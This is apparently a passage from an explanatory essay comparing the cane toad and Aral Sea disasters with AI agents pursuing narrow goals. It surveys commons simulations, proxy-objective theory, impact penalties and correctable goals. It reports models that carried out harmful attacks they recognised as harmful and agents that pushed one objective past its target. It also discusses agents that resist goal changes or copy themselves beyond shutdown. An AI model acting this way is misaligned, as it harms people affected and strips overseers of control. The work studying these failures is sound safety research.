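Since 2024, researchers have set similar tasks for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), puts five AI agents running on the same model in charge of a shared resource such as a fishery. According to *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a later study that uses GovSim, the agents choose their catches privately each month, learn what the others took and then discuss what to do. A run ends after 12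 months, or earlier if the stock collapses.

The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, and whatever the five agents leave doubles by the next month, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every time. If each takes just 2 tons more, they leave 40 tons the first month, which grow to 80. The next month they leave 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month they empty the lake.

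In 2024 only the largest and most powerful models ever sustained the resource in GovSim, and the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Communication between the agents was key to their success. Moxnes's experiments had removed rivalry between users, but GovSim has five competing users, so a collapse can result from rivalry or from a failure to understand the fishery.

Some agents can now work out the safe catch without help from the others. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives an example in which five agents follow a structured method of reasoning about their roles and the resource, and each independently takes 10 tons in the first month. One example doesn't establish a success rate, but it shows that the calculation doesn't have to be an obstacle.

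Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) is the fullest recent test. It ran eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba (the Qwen family) and Mistral, five times each per condition. Every agent needed seven units of fish a round, and any agent that fell short with no savings left dropped out of the simulation. In half the runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The laws could limit catches, share out savings or expel an agent.

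The table gives results for three versions of the fishery. In the second and third, the lake's capacity declines during the run, and the catch shown is the most the agents could sustain at the end. Five agents need 35 units a round.

| Fishery | Sustainable catch at the end | Lasted 12 rounds with no agent starving, without laws | The same, with laws | Lasted 12 rounds with at least one agent left, without laws | The same, with laws |
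|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 85.0% |
| Barely enough | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Too little | 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 20.0% | 25.0% |

In the plentiful fishery, the laws seem to have helped, although the improvement is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Rehm made. In the second fishery, the early rounds produced just enough surplus to cover the later shortage, so agents had to save it. A single early mistake could make starvation unavoidable, and almost every group failed.

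The third fishery could not feed five agents from the catch alone. Many agents proposed laws to expel a member, which would have reduced the demand for fish, but then voted them down. Across all three fisheries, proposals whose preview named the agent to be expelled passed only 1.6 per cent of the time. Rehm then put versions of one such law to a vote under controlled conditions. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named an agent who would be expelled immediately, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen later and the preview named no one.

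These agents often found a measure that could have saved the fishery but would not approve it. Letting the models reason at greater length raised the success rate in the third fishery from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and every group that succeeded did so by reducing its membership. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start raised the rate by the same amount, but all five agents survived in ten of the eleven successful runs.

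### BioBlue and the pursuit of a single quantity

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested one model at a time, so no other agent could cause a failure. They ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each on each of four tasks. Each run lasted 100 steps, and at every step the model received the current state, its past actions and a separate score for each objective.

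One task was to harvest a renewable resource. If *P* is the stock and *h* the harvest, the stock at the next step is the smaller of 20 and

(*P* − *h* + 1)^1.1.

From a full stock of 20 units, a model can take 5 at every step and the stock will always return to 20, which yields 500 units over 100 steps. If the model takes all 20 at the first step and then everything that regrows, it gets only one unit at each later step, or 119 in total.

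Neither model managed this resource well. GPT-4o mini let the stock grow to its maximum and then harvested too little, often repeating a needless pattern of ups and downs. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much, which slowed regrowth but did not exhaust the resource.

The other tasks required balance. The table combines these tasks' rules with the results that Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta summarised for a general audience in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*.

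| Task | What the model had to do | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Keep a fluctuating quantity within 10 units of a target | Both models largely succeeded |
| Two targets | Do the same for two independent quantities | Both models pushed one far above its target, and sometimes neglected the other |
| Two growing totals | Divide up to 10 units a step between them, with each extra unit worth less as a total grew | Both models often put everything into one total, but did much better with an explicit hint to balance |

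In the task with two targets, the models earned one point for each unit they added. If a quantity was more than 10 units from its target, they lost ten points for each unit of the difference, so driving a quantity ever higher lost points. Pihlakas and Kuriakose designed all the tasks so that a model could not score well by behaving badly, so the failures were not a way of exploiting the scoring.

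Many runs went well for tens of steps before going wrong, and the models seldom recovered. A model that balances two quantities for that long has presumably understood the task. A later abstract of *BioBlue* suggests that the models increasingly copied the pattern of their own recent actions and lost track of the original instructions. It does not explain why models fail this way only when they have several objectives.

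The evidence for these failures is limited. Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified the patterns partly by reading the logs and labelling what they saw, and another reader might label some runs differently. Both models date from 2024 and were small even then.

### Whether newer models do better

Newer models probably do better in a plentiful fishery. In Rehm's version without laws, the resource and at least one agent lasted to the end in 72.5 per cent of runs, averaged over eight models, some of them small. The best single model in 2024 stayed below 54 per cent. The rules differ, so the comparison is rough. Rehm did not test the most capable models of 2026, which might do better still.

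The improvement did not carry over to scarcity, and nobody has published results for newer models on the BioBlue tasks. Survival rates are also a crude measure. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which studies AI agents that share an energy supply, points out that earlier work does not show how far a group was from a sustainable outcome. Moxnes's comparison with the best possible income does show this for people.

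The tests point to several causes of failure. Moxnes's players expanded too far because they misunderstood how a stock changes over time. BioBlue's models more often seemed to understand the task but push one quantity too far anyway. Some of Rehm's agents identified a remedy and rejected it.

### What the simulations leave out

All these players had a goal that covered most of what mattered in their simulated world. Moxnes's players were supposed to maximise long-run income, which overfishing reduced. The Soviet planners had a narrower objective, and most of the harm from irrigation fell outside it. The experiments show that people can ruin a resource even when protecting it would serve their own goal, but they can't be used to estimate how often people would knowingly accept such damage to achieve something else.

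Designers also give players information that real managers seldom have. In the simulated fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents see the exact number of fish and whether it is rising or falling. They receive a warning when the population falls below 40 per cent of capacity and another at 20 per cent. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a version of GovSim in which the instructions include the largest catch that will not reduce next month's stock. Managers in Queensland could not have had a similar warning about monitor lizards, because nobody was counting them when the toads arrived.

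Institutions are mostly missing as well. Rehm's agents can pass laws, but they have no ministry whose budget grows with every canal and no health department that can order them to stop. Moxnes's players worked alone, with no outside expert to object to their decisions and no colleagues to dismiss the objection as pessimistic. Agents in GovSim do discuss their plans, but five copies of one model are likely to miss the same problems. No one in these experiments loses a livelihood if the fish disappear. Real institutions could make the results better or worse, since they can restrain a bad decision or protect it from criticism.

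The most serious omission is anything the designer did not think to include. A simulation built by the Queensland Bureau in 1935 would probably have contained cane, beetles and toads, and perhaps a few beneficial insects. A player could have managed that simulated field perfectly and still, in the real world, released an animal that poisoned the region's lizards and quolls.

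## How far the cases resemble an AI system with a narrow goal

### The comparison in AI safety writing

People who study AI safety worry about systems that pursue a narrow objective more thoroughly than any ministry could. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in 2014 that when a system can affect many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be very bad.

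*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, calls this the problem of negative side effects. A robot whose only goal is to move a box across a room may knock over a vase in its path. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell trace such effects to designers who leave out features that seem irrelevant but turn out to matter.

AI researchers often draw more general comparisons than the Aral Sea, though it would suit this argument well. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) points to well-meaning scientists and engineers who set out to modernise the world and unintentionally increased pollution and hastened climate change. *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, from the AI Safety Book textbook, warns that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects. Its example is a university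 that banned single-use water bottles, after which people bought more sugary drinks.

DiscoPosse's blog post *Beware of the AI Cane Toads* (2026) uses the cane toad to illustrate a different worry. It argues that if developers restrict their AI models too heavily, people will move to models with fewer safeguards, which will then spread "just like cane toads outcompeting native species because they face fewer natural checks". The ecology is slightly inaccurate, since the toads do most of their harm by poisoning predators. The post also compares AI models to the toads, whereas Russell's argument compares the AI system to the entomologists who chose the toad.

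### A mathematical model of an incomplete goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when an incomplete goal is certain to do damage. They describe the world by a list of attributes, *s*₁ to *s*ₗ, and a person's utility, *U*(*s*), rises with each of them. A resource constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, limits what is possible. *C* also rises with every attribute, so once the resources are fully in use, increasing one attribute requires reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

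The person can change the world only through a robot. The robot's goal, called a proxy, depends on only some of the attributes. The robot raises the proxy as far as the resources allow.

If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of them slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

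Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this final state need not be bad. Two further conditions must hold for the damage to be certain. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy must have a low enough minimum value. Then, for any level of utility, there is a minimum low enough that the robot ends up below that level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. Given some technical assumptions, the first condition holds when each attribute has diminishing returns, so that each further unit matters less relative to the resources it takes.

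One example is a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so they build the proxy from revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimizes this proxy, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes they could have chosen.

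### River water as the shared resource

The Aral Sea fits this model in outline. The shared resource is river water, the proxy is irrigated crops, and the missing attribute is the sea. The numbers below are invented. Suppose the rivers carry 100 units of water, of which *x* go to the fields and *y* to the sea. The crops are worth 10*x* − 0.05*x*² and the sea is worth 6*y* − 0.03*y*², so both have diminishing returns.

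| Water for the fields | Water for the sea | Value of the crops | Value of the sea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 62.5 | 37.5 | 430 | 183 | 613 |
| 100 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The total is highest when the fields get 62.5 units, because at that point one more unit is worth 3.75 in either place. A planner who counts only crops gives the fields all the water. Soviet experts expected the same outcome on the real rivers and approved of it.

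In this example people still end up better off than they started, with 500 rather than 300. They would end up worse off only if the empty sea caused more than 200 in harm, for instance through dust and illness, so it matters how low the floor is. The real sea could not lose more water than it held, which limited that loss, but the harm to people's health went beyond the value of the water.

Unlike the robot, the Soviet planners took the sea into account. They counted its fish, but they relied on average values for the water. In the example, the average unit is worth 5 in the fields and 3 in the sea. A planner who treats those averages as fixed will give every unit to the fields, even though the sea is part of the objective. So when a missing item is added to a system's goal, the goal must also reflect how the item's value rises as it becomes scarce.

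The model also leaves out how the sea affected the cotton. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, attributes compete for resources, but the loss of one does not otherwise damage another. The shrinking Aral Sea shortened the growing season in part of the Amu Darya delta and put salt on the fields.

Soviet irrigation also didn't get the most out of the water it took, whereas the robot would. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a mathematical problem closer to the Soviet case. An agent earns a large reward for reaching its real goal, but reaching it commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state, which keeps its average reward low. If the designers mistakenly attach even a twentieth of that reward to a step on the way, the agent does best by staying at that step forever.

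Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 once every thousand turns, or 0.1 a turn on average, while staying at the intermediate step gives 5 every turn. Building canals was such a step for the irrigation ministry, which received money and influence for it whether or not the cotton harvest grew. The theorem concerns one artificial example, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but it shows that even a small error in the reward can cause it.

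### The toad and a wrong picture of the world

The toad release fits the model less well. The limited flow of the rivers forced a trade-off between cotton and the sea, but nothing forced one between sugar and monitor lizards. The lizards died because the Bureau introduced a poisonous animal that they ate, and they would have died even if the toads had eaten no beetles.

The Bureau also failed at its own goal. A perfect optimiser with sugar production as its only goal and an accurate understanding of the greyback beetle would probably have left the toads in Hawaii, because toads and greybacks rarely meet. The entomologists' narrow goal explains why they did not ask about lizards, but they released an animal that was of little use to them because they had not tested their assumptions about the beetles.

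*Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) draws on the sociologist Robert Merton to divide the practices behind unintended consequences into ignorance, error and "immediacy of interests", which means putting quick benefits ahead of later ones. The Bureau's staff were ignorant of what toad poison would do to Australian predators, and they made an error in assuming that a result from Puerto Rico would hold for a different beetle.

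The Soviet case is harder to classify. The belief in a hard salt crust was wrong. But the experts who wanted to shrink the sea had considered the loss and thought it worthwhile. They were looking decades ahead, so they are not well described as focused on quick benefits. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that people with different priorities can classify the same case differently.

### Whether a more capable system would avoid the harm

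A sufficiently capable AI system might foresee what the entomologists and planners missed, which is a good objection to using the toad as a warning about advanced AI. Better prediction would probably have stopped the toads' release even if nobody had cared about wildlife, since they offered so little benefit.

That was partly luck, however. If toads had been excellent at killing greybacks, a system whose only goal was sugar production would have released them even though they killed lizards. The Nile perch did increase the catch in Lake Victoria, so a system designed only to increase the catch would have had every reason to introduce them.

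Better prediction does not prevent accepted side effects unless the objective changes too. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, give the example of a shirt company that chooses its textile supplier by cost alone and ends up with a factory where conditions are dangerous. The people who set up the calculation left out the workers carelessly if they did not know about the conditions, and deliberately if they did. Laufer and colleagues note that the calculation is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell which it was by looking at it. With better information, the company would know about the danger, but the cheapest factory would still rank first.

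A highly capable cotton planner would have avoided some of the Soviet mistakes by lining canals where the savings justified the cost, installing drains and noticing that salt was ruining the soil. But most of that salt probably did not come from the exposed seabed, so the planner could have dealt with much of it through better drainage and still let the sea disappear.

Some of the harm, such as the shorter growing season in the delta, would have given even this planner a reason to keep part of the sea. But the planner would have had no such reason to protect the fishery at Muynak or the health of people who did not work on the farms.

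Today's AI models differ from this imaginary planner because their developers train them on human writing and try to teach them to respect many values at once. Such a model might well raise the fate of the sea without prompting, but it might not act on its own warning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model could often identify an attack as harmful when asked separately and still carry it out in a test. In the *BioBlue* simulations, small models that had balanced two quantities for many steps began to push one of them far past its target. These results show that recognising a harm does not guarantee avoiding it, though they come from particular tests and do not establish how often AI agents knowingly cause harm in ordinary use.

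### Penalties for changing the world

One proposed remedy is to penalise an AI agent for its effects on everything outside its goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works in their model if the agent can keep every attribute the goal leaves out unchanged. Any gain in the proxy goal is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed.

In the Aral case, such a rule would have fixed the amount of water that reached the sea. The planners could still have expanded irrigation, but only with water they saved elsewhere, which would have pushed the government towards the canal repairs it neglected.

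Such a rule is much harder to write for things nobody has listed. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein suggested in 2017 that designers could compare the world with how it would have been if the AI had never existed, and penalise large differences. That penalty might have counted against the toad even though nobody had thought about its poison, because the toad's supporters expected it to thrive, and millions of new toads are a large difference.

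The same penalty would have counted against the moth that cleared the prickly pear, because destroying the cactus across millions of hectares is an enormous change, even though people wanted it. To allow it, the designers would have had to tell the system which large changes were welcome, but the penalty was meant to spare them from listing everything people care about.

Penalising irreversible changes more heavily than others would fit the ecological cases better. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest designing agents that prefer actions people can easily reverse. Digging a canal would then incur a smaller penalty than releasing an animal that breeds. But the larger penalty would also have applied to the moth. The canals, meanwhile, became hard to close once farms and towns depended on them, so a system that considered only the engineering would have underestimated how permanent they were.

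Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite limited experimental support for impact penalties. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues compared several versions of these penalties in gridworlds, small simulated grids in which an agent moves from square to square. A designer can list every possible state of such a grid, which nobody can do for a river basin. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expected that it would remain difficult to make impact penalties work reliably.

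### Uncertain goals and goals that people can change

Another approach is to build agents that treat their stated goal as incomplete. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that an agent allow for its ignorance of what people really want and avoid disturbing things whose value is unclear.

Uncertainty can make an agent more careful. Suppose an agent thinks a project is equally likely to have a value of 10 or -20. If it goes ahead, it will lose 5 on average. If it first asks someone who knows the value, it will proceed only in the good case and gain 5 on average. An agent that is certain of its goal gains nothing by asking.

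Having an AI agent ask people when it is uncertain helps only if it asks the right people. At the Aral Sea, the irrigation ministry would have told the agent to carry on, while the fishermen at Muynak would have told it to stop. In Queensland, nobody knew whether the toads were safe, and an agent could have asked every entomologist at the Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations and received sincere reassurance. It would have needed to run a trial, or at least ask what happens to a lizard that eats a toad.

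Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who watches the robot and regularly gives it a new goal or switches it off. Without further assumptions, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch the robot off immediately, because it might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain. They can guarantee an improvement if the robot wastes nothing and does not interfere with the person's ability to change the goal, the person always includes in the goal the attributes that currently matter most, and the world changes slowly enough for the person to keep up.

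The result is stronger if all other attributes must also stay fixed. If the goal at each step consists of the attributes that currently matter most and least per unit of resources, the process eventually reaches the best possible state. In the water example, the person would keep moving water from the sea to the fields until a unit of water was worth the same in both.

The Aral Sea shrank slowly enough for this kind of supervision. But the government kept expanding irrigation after it knew about the dust storms, and the chance to correct a goal helps little if the people in charge do not want to correct it. They also had to watch more than the sea's level, which held steady while the deltas absorbed most of the early losses. AI Safety Book gives a similar warning about AI, that a complex system that is safe when small may behave in new ways when people scale it up.

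In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, switching off the robot stops all change. By contrast, when the Department of Health banned further toad releases in 1935, the toads already around Gordonvale kept breeding. Switching off an AI agent would likewise not stop its effects if the agent had already copied itself to other computers or started a process that no longer needed it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

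Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model one robot and one person who knows what they want. Many people with different aims decided the fate of the Aral Sea. Much of the trouble came from the government's own objective rather than from subordinates misunderstanding it, so a perfectly obedient AI system working for the irrigation ministry would have helped to drain the sea. Making AI systems follow their users' wishes would not solve that problem, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the question of how to combine several people's preferences to later work.

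Politicians also overrode experts in several of the cases. Australia's prime minister overruled the health officials who had banned the toad, and Mao dismissed the biologists who defended sparrows. These episodes are better evidence of how a company or government might treat its own safety staff than of how an AI system would behave.

The people involved also had concerns beyond their main goal. Mungomery had written about the danger of upsetting nature's balance, and Polad-Zade worried about what farmers would eat if the government cut irrigation. Others can argue with specialists like these, who may change their minds. Argument might not sway an AI system with a fixed goal, although the system would have no career or budget to protect.

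The damage was slow and regional. Toads took decades to spread across northern Australia, and most of the world never depended on the Aral Sea. Outsiders could therefore help, as the World Bank did by partly funding the dam that revived the northern sea. AI agents can act much faster and in many places at once, which would leave people less time to notice a mistake.

Neither case threatened humanity, and the canals and toads could not work out how to defeat the people trying to stop them. That ability is central to the more extreme fears about AI. The claim that a narrow goal could lead an AI system to cause a global catastrophe therefore needs evidence about AI systems themselves.

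People remember these cases because they went wrong. Every insect released against a weed served a narrow objective, yet only about 1 per cent are known to have seriously harmed other plants. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to a robot that never stops pursuing its objective. A specialist insect, however, starves when it runs out of food, as the cactus moth did after eating most of Queensland's prickly pear.
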